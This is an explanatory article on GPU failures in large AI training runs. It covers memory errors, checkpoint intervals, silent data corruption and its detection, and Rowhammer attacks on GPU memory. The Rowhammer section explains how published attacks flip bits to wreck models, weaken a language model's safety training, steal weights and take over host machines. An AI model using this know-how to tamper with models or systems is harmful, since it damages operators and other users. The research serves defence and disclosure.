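On the H100s, the recovery mechanisms limited the effects of 92% of uncorrectable memory errors, leaving the GPU usable. But all ten jobs that encountered a contained error failed, five on each type of GPU.

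In one case, a job had been running on an H100 for nearly 23 hours when an uncorrectable error appeared in the log. The job ended 11 seconds later. The server then took no new jobs for about 19 hours, because the operators had to let other work on it finish before they could reset the GPU and complete the row remapping. This was much longer than the average time to service a failed node, which was 2.2 hours for the H100s and 0.88 hours for the A100s.

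The H100s had an uncorrectable memory error once every 89,000 GPU-hours on average, 3.2 times as often as the A100s, which had one every 283,000. Most of the difference comes from the H100s having more memory, 96 gigabytes per GPU instead of 40. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was only 24% shorter on the H100s, and that difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only 34 errors on the A100s and 24 on the H100s. These H100s also share a module with a CPU, and Cui and colleagues caution that ordinary H100s may behave differently.

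They also argue, partly from eight failed remappings, that the H100 has too few spare rows for its larger memory. But they identified those failures by Xid 64, which NVIDIA defines as a failure to *record* a remapping, so the spare rows may not have run out.

Outside the memory, the newer H100s did better than the A100s. The GPU System Processor was a serious weak point on the A100s, and all 31 jobs that encountered one of its timeouts failed. The H100s had only three such errors.

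### Checkpoints

Containment doesn't save the training job, so operators rely on *checkpoints*, which are copies, in ordinary storage, of the model's weights and the other values needed to continue training. After a failure, the operator replaces the faulty machine, loads the last checkpoint, and repeats the training done since it was saved.

One faulty GPU can force thousands of working ones to stop and reload, because most large training runs are synchronous. Each GPU calculates gradients from its share of the data, and the GPUs then combine their results before any of them starts the next step. If one GPU stops, the others have to wait. The operator can't simply drop it and continue. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the usual communication software needs a complete list of participants at the start, so all the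 GPUs have to reconnect and reload.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure, but each save takes time. Suppose a save stops training for a time $\delta$, the interval between saves is $\tau$, and failures occur once every $M$ hours on average. Saving costs a fraction $\delta/\tau$ of the time. A failure loses half an interval on average, which costs another $\tau/2M$. The total is smallest when

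$$\tau = \sqrt{2\delta M}.$$

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, or one every 78 hours. If a save takes 40 seconds, roughly what the cluster's data volumes and write speeds imply, the best interval is about 79 minutes. The actual interval was about 134 minutes for most of the run. By the formula, that would lose 1.9% of the time instead of 1.7%, so the best interval would have saved little. Loading checkpoints added more lost time than that difference, at a median of 31 minutes per restart. The rule assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment, which Lablup found was not quite true.

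Fast recovery also reduces the number of spare GPUs an operator needs. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 H100s to make progress. Keeping the job available 99.9% of the time required 5% extra GPUs, or 31, when recovery took 2.2 hours, but only 2% when it took five minutes.

### How often large runs stop

The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the run, and 419 were unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, and GPU problems accounted for 58.7%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1% of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, including their links to each other, and 17.2% to HBM3 memory, the two largest categories of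 GPU problem. Even so, the run was training effectively more than 90% of the time.

The average amount of GPU time between unexpected interruptions was

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 54 \times 24}{419} \approx 50{,}700 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or about 5.8 years for a single GPU. That would be respectable for a single machine. But if every GPU adds the same risk and failures are independent, the time between interruptions shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs. At the Llama rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes, and would get through a full hour without stopping only about 14% of the time.

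Other fleets have different failure rates. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues, who also work mainly at Meta, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, they put the time between failures at 18 minutes. The table converts these figures to a common scale, assuming eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job.

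| Source of the rate | GPU-hours per interruption | Time between interruptions at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta (*TrainMover*) | 8,100 | 5 minutes |
| 100,000-GPU figure (Salpekar and colleagues) | 30,000 | 18 minutes |
| 504 B200s (Lablup) | 39,100 | 23 minutes |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| 32,000-GPU job (Salpekar and colleagues) | 83,500 | 50 minutes |

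The rates differ by a factor of ten, so half an hour is only a rough estimate. Some of the spread must come from what each operator counted, since several of these figures include software bugs and maintenance as well as broken hardware. Some GPUs are also riskier than others. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. If the two figures from Salpekar and colleagues are both right, failures grew faster than the number of GPUs. With proportional growth, going from 32,000 GPUs to 100,000 would have given an interruption about every 50 minutes, but the reported figure is every 18.

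Memory causes a large but variable share of failures. HBM3 was the leading cause of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, accounting for 155 of them (22.9%). Faulty GPU computation had previously been the leading cause, but it fell to fourth after Meta fixed specific faults and became quicker to isolate misbehaving GPUs. In Lablup's much smaller sample, only two of the 17 failures were memory errors, while the share was 38.9% in a ByteDance classification that Lablup cites.

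Recovery takes longer on larger clusters too. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger scale took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for useful training, or 44% of the time.

One remedy is to divide the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, while the rest continue training. The returning replica copies the current weights from the others as they train and contributes a gradient of zero for that step, after which all the replicas hold the same weights again. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80%.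 However, the amount of data per step varies whenever a replica is missing. In experiments with 256 GPUs, this made training somewhat more variable but did not significantly harm the final model. Applying that result to 100,000 GPUs is an extrapolation.

### What a rising count of corrected errors means

Moving a job off a GPU before it fails would be much less disruptive than waiting for the failure. However, the number of corrected errors is a poor predictor of failure in the field, even though it seems an obvious one.

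*Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 60,000 HBM2 chips in 19 data centres over two years. The logs contained 466 million corrected errors and only 3,334 uncorrectable errors that affected running programs. All of the corrected errors came from 808 chips, an average of more than half a million each. A huge count may therefore come from a few bad cells whose errors the code keeps correcting.

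The researchers trained models to predict uncorrectable errors from the history of corrected ones, but the models missed about 85% of the failures, and about 78% of their alarms were false. Simple thresholds, such as 500 corrected errors in a day, did little better. Sudden bursts were somewhat more informative. Of the servers that had at least ten corrected errors within a minute, 26% also had an uncorrectable error at some point, compared with 16% of those without such a burst.

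*Cordial*, a newer study by Gu, Gu and colleagues, found a similar pattern in hardware used to train large AI models. It covered more than 80,000 HBM stacks attached to over 10,000 processors. Nearly 5,500 processors had corrected errors, but only 418 had an uncorrectable error that affected running work, and 243 of those had shown no earlier error. So at most 175 of the processors with corrected errors, about 3%, went on to fail in this way. Earlier errors were almost useless for predicting which individual memory rows would fail, because 95.6% of the rows that failed had none logged beforehand.

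Still, an operator shouldn't ignore a count that suddenly starts rising faster. One of Lablup's GPUs remapped 254 rows because of corrected errors, most of them within about a week, without any uncorrectable errors or Xid alarms. The host computer later stopped recognising the GPU, and the operators replaced it. This is a single case, and the memory may not have caused the final failure, but the trend would have justified testing the card or moving a long job elsewhere. A low count is much less useful, because it doesn't establish that the memory will keep working and doesn't reflect faults in the arithmetic units.

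An uncorrectable error is a strong warning of another. In the data from Wu and colleagues, more than half of the banks that had one uncorrectable error during operation had at least one more, and 83% of these repeat errors came within an hour of the previous one. *Cordial* found that in 68% of failing banks, the errors clustered in one narrow band of rows. An operator who restarts a job on the same GPU after an uncorrectable error, relying on page offlining to avoid the faulty memory, therefore takes a considerable risk for the next hour.

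## Silent data corruption: wrong results without an alarm

Suppose an accelerator multiplies two matrices, and a faulty circuit turns an entry that should be 19 into 23. The memory controller calculates check bits for 23 and stores a valid code word. Every later read passes its check, because the memory still holds exactly what it received. No error appears in the log, and the program continues with the wrong number. This is an example of silent data corruption (SDC).

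### Where silent errors come from

The main source seems to be defective logic, which is lasting damage to the circuits that calculate. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe eight faulty machines from ByteDance's training clusters. Seven of them miscalculated. The faults affected matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales values between layers) and attention (the step where a language model calculates how much each word should draw on the others). In one case the researchers traced the fault to a single execution unit of the GPU. Its wrong values came mostly in groups of four, at regular intervals across the output, and only when the unit's matrix circuits did the calculation. Its vector circuits gave the right answer from the same inputs.

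A healthy chip can also corrupt data silently in circuits that have no check bits. A particle strike can change a number in the buffers between memory and the arithmetic units, after one check and before the hardware calculates new check bits. A strike can also corrupt the control signals that select the operation and the data. Altenbernd and colleagues add that some communication paths lack protection. However, Lei and colleagues saw no errors from communication at ByteDance, and they think the layers of checks on the links explain this.

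Memory contributes to silent corruption when its error-correcting code miscorrects a word with three or more flipped bits. One of the eight ByteDance machines had faulty memory that changed a single bit of a stored number. The code should have repaired that error, so miscorrection doesn't seem to be the explanation, and the researchers suspect that the error correction itself failed. *SDCs in the Wild*, another ByteDance study, ruled out memory as the source of its cases, so such faults are probably uncommon.

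### How often it happens

Engineers first drew attention to the problem in ordinary processors. In 2021, Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* and Google's *Cores That Don't Count* described data-centre processors that miscalculated because of defects in individual chips, often only at certain temperatures or levels of use. Google later estimated that an SDC event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions to its Llama 3 run, about 1.4%, to SDC.

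Meta's six cases were all errors that stopped the job. Lei and colleagues looked for errors that don't, by running a detector inside ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, only three of which had caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. This interval is close to Google's estimate, though Google used different chips and the interval depends on how many chips a job uses.

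Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. Other checks, such as replaying whole training tasks, found only one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that the detector didn't cover. The true number may be higher, because a very rare error could get past all of these checks.

All 18 incidents came from GPUs with lasting faults, and the researchers could reproduce the errors. The errors took anywhere from seconds to days to recur. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later.

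Many of the faults developed in use, so thorough testing of new hardware would not have caught them. Among the 23 defective GPUs in *SDCs in the Wild*, tests before deployment caught a quarter. Another quarter showed their first errors within two months and another 10% within six, while the remaining 40% lasted about a year before showing any. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits.

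### What a defective GPU gets wrong

A defective GPU gives the right answer most of the time. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one such GPU, and only one run went visibly wrong. They then replayed a single matrix multiplication from the job 920,000 times. One entry in the result should have been about $-8.6 \times 10^{20}$, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. In *SDCs in the Wild*, some GPUs failed on every replay of the work that had exposed their defects, and others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays. One GPU made mistakes only when its inputs fell within certain ranges.

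Real defective GPUs are scarce and hard to control, so Tung and colleagues simulated them. They took the detailed circuit design of a data-centre GPU, cut down to two multiprocessors, and held one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1. They ran 63 small test programs on the faulty versions, which used more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 combinations of fault and program produced silent corruption, and 28,000 caused an alarm or a hang.

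Just over half of the corrupted values were zeros, about 48% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, and only 1% were infinities or "not a number" (NaN). The zeros were partly due to the set-up, because the output memory held zeros at the start and a fault that stopped a calculation left them in place. In a real job, the same fault might leave old data behind instead.

Many training programs stop when they detect an infinity or a NaN. By these figures, that check would miss about 99% of corrupted values, although a fault that corrupts many values at once is more likely to trigger it.

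Individual faults in the control circuits did the most damage, often corrupting 20 to 75% of a multiprocessor's output. Faults in the arithmetic units corrupted fewer values each, but these units fill most of the chip and so have more places for a defect. A GPU handles calculations in groups of 32, and wrong values often recurred at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth position in the group. Fewer than 40% of the altered numbers had just one flipped bit, compared with 72 to 98% in reports on CPUs. Experiments that flip one random bit at a time are therefore a poor model of a damaged GPU. The simulation is also imperfect, because its faults were always present and many real ones come and go.

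### When training recovers and when it doesn't

Each training step begins with a forward pass, which runs the model and calculates its loss. A backward pass then works back through the layers to calculate the gradients, and the optimiser uses them to adjust the weights. The effect of an error depends on where in this cycle it occurs, how often it recurs and how stable the training is.

A cloud provider gave Ma and colleagues rare access to 15 nodes with real defects. Each node was a server with several accelerators and had failed the provider's tests. The researchers ran the same training on each defective node and on a healthy one. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy nodes produced bit-identical results and any difference had to come from the defect.

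The effect on a single training step was small. Some nodes made no errors in certain tests, while on the worst node nearly 3% of the values in the attention calculations were wrong, some by a factor of thousands. Even so, the resulting error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their overall size.

Over 2,500 steps, the loss on every defective node matched the loss on the healthy one almost exactly, but the weights drifted apart. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most defective nodes, even though the nodes' error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. An error seems to push training onto a different path, which then keeps diverging even without further errors. The drift does not necessarily make the model worse. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, defective nodes usually changed its answers no more than shuffling the training data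 did.

The exceptions were loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss. On one of the question-answering tasks, the loss spiked on several defective nodes, and most of the runs recovered. On one node, the spike came too near the end of training for the run to recover. The finished model got every question wrong, whereas the same training on a healthy node gave 90.8% accuracy.

Unstable training makes such damage more likely. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained a model from scratch on each of 12 defective nodes. With a low learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, the worst node finished with a loss 0.17% above the healthy node's. With a rate ten times higher, five nodes finished more than 0.5% worse, and training on one of them broke down. The early steps were the most vulnerable.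 At the same high rate, the largest gap was 0.05% when a healthy node ran the first 2,000 steps before the defective nodes took over.

Larger models may also be more vulnerable. One node made no errors with the standard model but produced NaNs with a wider one, perhaps because the larger calculations put more stress on the hardware.

Deliberately injecting faults shows more clearly what happens within a training step. In the bit-flip experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, while faults in the backward pass could corrupt the gradients and raise the loss for longer.

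Much of the protection came from gradient clipping, a standard precaution that scales all the gradients down when their combined size exceeds a limit. Without it, one enormous gradient could stop training, because the optimiser divides each adjustment by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Once that average became infinite, the adjustments became zero. Clipping prevented this, but if the combined size of the gradients is infinite, clipping multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by infinity, which is zero. One bad GPU in a large job could therefore waste a whole step's work by thousands of good ones, although Altenbernd and colleagues didn't test this.

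The frequency of the faults made a large difference. The table gives the loss of a 60-million-parameter model after 1,000 steps with faults in one backward calculation.

| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| One in 10 | 4.77 |
| One in 100 | 4.33 |
| One in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| None | 4.30 |

Training apparently tolerates occasional errors, but repeated ones can add up. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers injected a fault about once every 100 steps and let it last for up to five steps. The faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Fault-free training reached these higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. The faults were far more frequent than in real training, and the researchers chose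 the calculations where faults did the most harm. However, they avoided the highest exponent bits, where faults often produce NaNs.

A fault's initial effect on the loss is a poor guide to its lasting effect. *TrainSDC* injected faults into two models with fewer than 140 million parameters, corrupting 100,000 values at a time in 1% of training steps. In the forward pass, faults in the layers' outputs and in the information that attention passes along caused the largest loss spikes, but these mostly faded. Faults in the *queries* and *keys*, the numbers that determine how much each word draws on the others, barely disturbed the loss at first but left the largest differences by the end of training. They had changed which words the model attended to, and later updates built on that change. Faults in the backward pass did similar damage almost regardless of where they occurred.

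The experiments differed widely in how small an effect they could detect, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that forward faults mostly fade. TrainSDC counted a change in the final loss as meaningful if it exceeded the differences between fault-free runs, which were less than 0.0005. Altenbernd and colleagues' fault-free runs varied by about 0.006 depending on their random starting weights, so lasting damage from a forward fault could easily have been too small for them to detect.

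The faults in these experiments were temporary. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) studied permanent defects, including those that cause errors only some of the time. The team collected more than 6,000 error patterns from simulated damage to NVIDIA's H100 and reproduced them in 7,664 training runs. Models withstood infrequent errors, but faults in some parts of the chip, and in certain number formats, made training diverge even at moderate error rates.

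### Screening and replay

The simplest defence is to test GPUs and remove the defective ones, but standard tests often miss them. The table shows how many of the known defective GPUs in *SDCs in the Wild* each method found.

| Method | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs that expose faults | 37.5% |
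| Watching the loss and the size of the gradients | 25% |
| Checking the optimiser's values against calculated limits | 50% |
| Replaying the training job | 100% |

Lei and colleagues had a similar experience with the vendor's diagnostic tests, which took hours and found only two of their eight faulty machines. However, all eight had already passed strict screening, which had removed the machines with easily detected faults. An earlier ByteDance report put the success rate of such tests at about 70%.

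The perfect score for replay is also somewhat misleading, because it could include only GPUs with confirmed faults. In tests with artificial faults, replay found 91%. Watching the loss found only 16% and took an average of 127 steps, compared with three for replay.

Replay works well because it repeats the calculation that went wrong with the same data. The usual difficulty is knowing when to try it. At ByteDance, a GPU once miscounted how many pieces of text to send to one part of a model. The program later crashed at a correct line of code, with an error about mismatched array sizes that looked like a software bug. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and six had loss spikes at different steps. A software bug would normally have caused spikes at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

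ByteDance's replay system, SDCHunter, reloads the last checkpoint and has two halves of the cluster process the same data. It compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. Once it finds a group of GPUs whose results differ from the others', the operators remove that group and training resumes, usually within an hour. The system then replays the suspect group's work layer by layer against a healthy group until it reaches the first wrong number, which identifies the faulty GPU.

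The replay runs less than 4% slower than normal training. It requires healthy GPUs to produce identical results, so the training program must add numbers in a fixed order even when GPUs exchange data over the network. ByteDance found that the fixed order changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. The system's main weakness is that it starts only when somebody notices a problem, so an error without symptoms never triggers it.

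### Checking calculations as they run

Doing every calculation twice and comparing the results would catch silent errors without waiting for symptoms, but it doubles the computation. Correcting an error by majority vote requires doing each calculation three times. Ma and colleagues suggest a version that needs less extra hardware, for jobs in which many groups of accelerators train copies of the same model. One spare group repeats the work of a different group at each step. With 100 groups, this would need about 1% more hardware and check each group once every 100 steps.

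To save memory, many training jobs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Lei and colleagues' detector compares fingerprints of the original and recalculated results, which must match exactly. This comparison found 12 of their 18 incidents. The full detector, which also uses checksums, slowed training by only 0.86%. Repeating work on the same GPU can't catch a defect that gives the same wrong answer both times, but the defects at ByteDance were irregular enough for the method to work.

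Training software can also watch for suspicious updates and repeat only those steps. Altenbernd and colleagues monitored the size of each weight update before the optimiser applied it. If the size jumped, especially along with the gradients, the program recalculated the step. The method returned the final loss to its fault-free level in all three of their models and slowed training by about 1%.

The method did less well in *TrainSDC*, which tested it with errors in only ten values at a time. It removed about 40% of the damage and slowed training by 11 to 12%. A check for infinities and NaNs removed none of the damage. *TrainSDC*'s own method repeats just the query and key calculations, checks for GPUs whose values suddenly grow or shrink compared with the others, and scales the gradients to make bit flips less harmful. It almost eliminated the damage, with an overhead of 1.65% on one model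 and 6.76% on another.

Both teams switched the fault off while the program repeated the step. That is reasonable for a particle strike, but the faults at ByteDance were lasting defects, which might corrupt the second attempt too. Repeating the step on a different GPU would be safer.

Limiting the damage has had mixed results. Pei, Lausen and Karypis capped individual gradient values so that a corrupted one could not dominate an update. A tight cap kept training from breaking down on defective nodes but made it noticeably worse on healthy ones. A cap that adapted to each gradient's recent history did better but could not prevent NaNs in the wide model. Skipping the steps that contained NaNs did not save that run, which diverged after about 1,500 steps.

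### Checksums on matrix products

Matrix multiplication has a property that makes it much cheaper to check than to repeat. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham described the method in 1984. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column sums of $C$ can be predicted without calculating $C$. The columns of $A$ add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying this pair by $B$ gives

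$$4\times5+6\times7=62 \quad\text{and}\quad 4\times6+6\times8=72.$$

The row sums work the same way. The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by this pair gives

$$1\times11+2\times15=41 \quad\text{and}\quad 3\times11+4\times15=93.$$

If the hardware produces 23 instead of 19, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the first row to 45 instead of 41. The error must lie where that row and column cross. Both sums are 4 too high, so subtracting 4 from 23 restores the correct value of 19.

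Some combinations of errors cancel out. If the hardware had produced

$$\begin{pmatrix}23&18\\39&54\end{pmatrix},$$

all four entries would be wrong by 4, yet the columns would still add up to 62 and 72 and the rows to 41 and 93. Independent errors are very unlikely to balance like this.

This saves a lot of computation when the matrices are large. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while predicting both sets of sums takes $2n^2$. For $n=4{,}096$, that is about 0.05% more multiplications. The actual overhead is higher because the GPU must also add up the entries and keep some data for later checks. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, Lei and colleagues' full detector slowed training by about 1.6% on average when it checked only row sums, and by 2.35% when it checked columns as well. In production, it checks only a sample of the matrix products.

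The example uses whole numbers, which add up exactly. Accelerators use floating-point numbers and round as they go, so the two ways of calculating a sum usually differ slightly even on perfect hardware. A practical check therefore raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds a tolerance. Ma and colleagues used the rule

$$\lVert Cw-A(Bw)\rVert_\infty > k\,u\,\lVert A\rVert_\infty\lVert B\rVert_\infty .$$

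Here $w$ is a column of ones, so the left side is the largest difference between an actual and a predicted row sum. On the right, $k$ is the number of products summed in each entry of $C$, and $u$ is the largest relative error from rounding one number. The norm $\lVert A\rVert_\infty$ is the largest row sum of the absolute values of $A$'s entries. In the small example, $k=2$ and the norms are 7 and 15. With 32-bit numbers, for which $u=2^{-24}$, the tolerance is about 0.0000125, so an error of 4 far exceeds it.

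The tolerance grows with the size of the matrices, so in training it lets small errors through. The common bfloat16 format also rounds about 65,000 times more coarsely than 32-bit numbers, so the assumptions behind the rule no longer hold. When Ma and colleagues tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy nodes. Even with 32-bit numbers, it regularly found errors on only one of the defective nodes. Many errors were probably too small to detect, and some may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The check may also have reduced the errors by slowing the accelerators down.

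Lei and colleagues solved much of the rounding problem. Matrix circuits typically multiply bfloat16 numbers but add the products in 32-bit format and round only the final result. The researchers calculated their checksums before this rounding. The check caught nearly all artificial errors as large as the typical rounding difference. Checksums calculated after rounding reached the same detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

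The detector used the tolerance only to select suspicious calculations, which the GPU repeated during idle moments. It reported an incident if the repeated result differed from the original by even one bit. A tolerance set slightly too low therefore wasted some time but didn't cause false reports. The tolerance rose after an alarm and fell during quiet periods, so it followed normal changes in the size of the numbers.

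These checksums work only for linear operations such as matrix multiplication. Other parts of a model, such as normalisation, need a different check, for example repeating the calculation and comparing the results.

### When the program loads the wrong matrix

Suppose the hardware is perfect, but a mistake in the program makes it load an outdated matrix $B'$ instead of $B$:

$$B'=\begin{pmatrix}8&7\\6&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB'=\begin{pmatrix}20&17\\48&41\end{pmatrix}.$$

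Every entry differs from the product the user wanted. But the program predicts the sums from the matrix it has loaded, so the predictions change too.

| Sum | Predicted from $A$ and $B'$ | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First column | $4\times8+6\times6=68$ | $20+48=68$ |
| Second column | $4\times7+6\times5=58$ | $17+41=58$ |
| First row | $1\times15+2\times11=37$ | $20+17=37$ |
| Second row | $3\times15+4\times11=89$ | $48+41=89$ |

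All four checks pass because the hardware multiplied the matrices correctly. Repeating the calculation on another GPU would give the same product, and the memory's error-correcting code would detect no error in $B'$. To find the mistake, somebody would need a separate record of which matrix the program should have loaded.

Hardware checks sometimes catch software bugs by accident. During the ByteDance deployment, a bug made the training software write data outside the proper area of memory, which changed the result of a repeated calculation and set off an alarm. The detector would have missed a bug that loaded the same wrong matrix both times, because the two results would have matched.

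## Rowhammer: when an attacker chooses the errors

Rowhammer is an attack that changes bits in memory without writing to them. A program reads some rows of memory cells so often that bits flip in the rows beside them. The program is allowed to read its own data and reads nothing else, but the flipped bits may belong to another user or to the tables that keep users' memory separate. Researchers have studied Rowhammer in ordinary computers since 2014. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto showed that it also works on a GPU card's own memory.

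### How reading one row disturbs another

To read a cell, the memory must open the whole row that contains it, then close that row before opening another in the same bank. Each opening makes the neighbouring rows lose charge slightly faster. The effect lasts only until the next refresh, which recharges every cell to the value it appears to hold. If a cell has lost too much charge by then, the refresh writes the wrong value back.

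A bank needs about 45 nanoseconds between row openings, so a program could cause about 700,000 of them in the 32 milliseconds between refreshes. Flipping a bit takes far fewer. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits first flipped after 139,000 openings in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the newer DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, the low-power memory used in phones. Smaller cells are easier to disturb. More frequent refreshing would help, but to keep openings between refreshes below 10,000, the hardware would have to refresh every row about 70 times as often, and the memory can't do other work in a bank while refreshing it.

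Manufacturers defend against Rowhammer with *target row refresh*. A circuit in the memory chip tracks which rows programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers open many decoy rows until it loses track of the ones used in the attack. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) notes that an earlier attack of this kind caused bit flips in roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules. Manufacturers don't publish how target row refresh works in graphics memory, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it protects those chips.

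### Eight flips and a ruined model

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin and colleagues attacked an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card that cloud providers also rent out and that has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. With the error-correcting code off, they hammered four memory banks for about 30 hours and flipped eight bits, each in a different row.

One flip was enough to ruin a model. In the experiment, the attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, and the attacker arranged for the victim's model to occupy the memory with the weak cell. The flip changed the top exponent bit of one weight. In float16, the format of these weights, that turns 0.5 into 32,768. Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models, and all five fell below 1% accuracy, one of them from 80% to 0.1%. Ko and colleagues needed roughly 130 random flips to reduce a language model to chance accuracy. The models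 are too different for a close comparison, but choosing the bit clearly makes a large difference.

An attacker can also choose bit flips that weaken a language model's safety training, which may be much harder to notice than flips that make the model get almost everything wrong.

The team told NVIDIA about the attack in January 2025, and that July NVIDIA published a security notice urging customers to turn on system-level ECC. NVIDIA added that the risk varies with the "DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings", according to The Hacker News (2025). The advice made sense for this attack because all eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC would have corrected. However, ECC slowed AI models on the A6000 by up to 10% and used some of the GPU's memory.

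Not everyone could follow the advice to turn on ECC. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. A provider the researchers used for later work gave customers no way to turn it on. Many consumer cards don't have the option. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes the researchers as saying that for desktop and laptop GPUs without ECC "there are no known mitigations".

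### From one flip to the whole machine

In 2026, three papers demonstrated Rowhammer attacks on a GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as users' data, so a bit flip can change them. If a flip redirects one of the attacker's addresses to a page that holds page-table entries, the attacker can rewrite those entries and gain access to all the memory on the card, including other users' models and data.

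The attacker can sometimes reach the host computer's memory too, because a page-table entry can also point there. The host's main defence is the IOMMU (input–output memory management unit), hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory an attached device can reach. Two of the papers, *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge*, describe attacks that reached the host's memory with the IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, the host's basic configuration.

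Hu and colleagues also tested 25 cards from the Ampere generation and the newer Ada generation. Nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable, which showed that the first A6000 was not unusual. Their method produced an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two in *GPUHammer*.

The third paper, *GPUBreach*, took control of the host even with the IOMMU on. The driver has to share some of the host's memory with the GPU, so the IOMMU lets the GPU write there. The researchers altered data in this shared memory that the driver trusted. This caused the driver to write outside its own data, inside the operating system's core, which gave the attacker full administrator rights. The IOMMU worked as designed, and the attack also relied on flaws in the driver.

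The researchers also used their control of the GPU's memory to steal secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library while it was using the GPU, and to copy a language model's weights. By changing a single branch in the machine code of NVIDIA's matrix library, they cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero. The GPU executed the altered code correctly, and the models' weights were unchanged, so comparing them with a clean copy would not have revealed the attack.

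NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid the team a $600 reward. But all three attacks still assumed that ECC was off.

### Random errors and chosen errors

SECDED codes work well against accidents because two independent flips rarely land in the same word, but an attacker can deliberately cause two flips in one word. Suppose a word has two weak cells next to a row that the attacker hammers, and each cell flips nine times out of ten. Both will flip about 81% of the time, because the same action causes both errors. A random double error will probably not recur in the same place, but an attacker can repeat one because weak cells usually stay weak. The attacker can search the card for words with two or three weak cells, try to get valuable data placed there, and hammer again.

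An error-correcting code protects well enough against accidents if almost all damaged words have only one wrong bit, but an attacker may need only one exception among billions of words to break into the machine. Scrubbing stops random flips from building up over hours or weeks, but it doesn't help much against hammering, which can cause several flips within one refresh period.

GPU attacks produced too few flips to find such words until Lin and colleagues published *GPUThor* in August 2026. Earlier attacks hammered each decoy row about as much as the rows next to the target. *GPUThor* concentrated on the rows next to the target, hammering them up to 6.6 times as intensively as *GPUHammer* did, while still evading target row refresh. The table shows the number of flips with ECC off.

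| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
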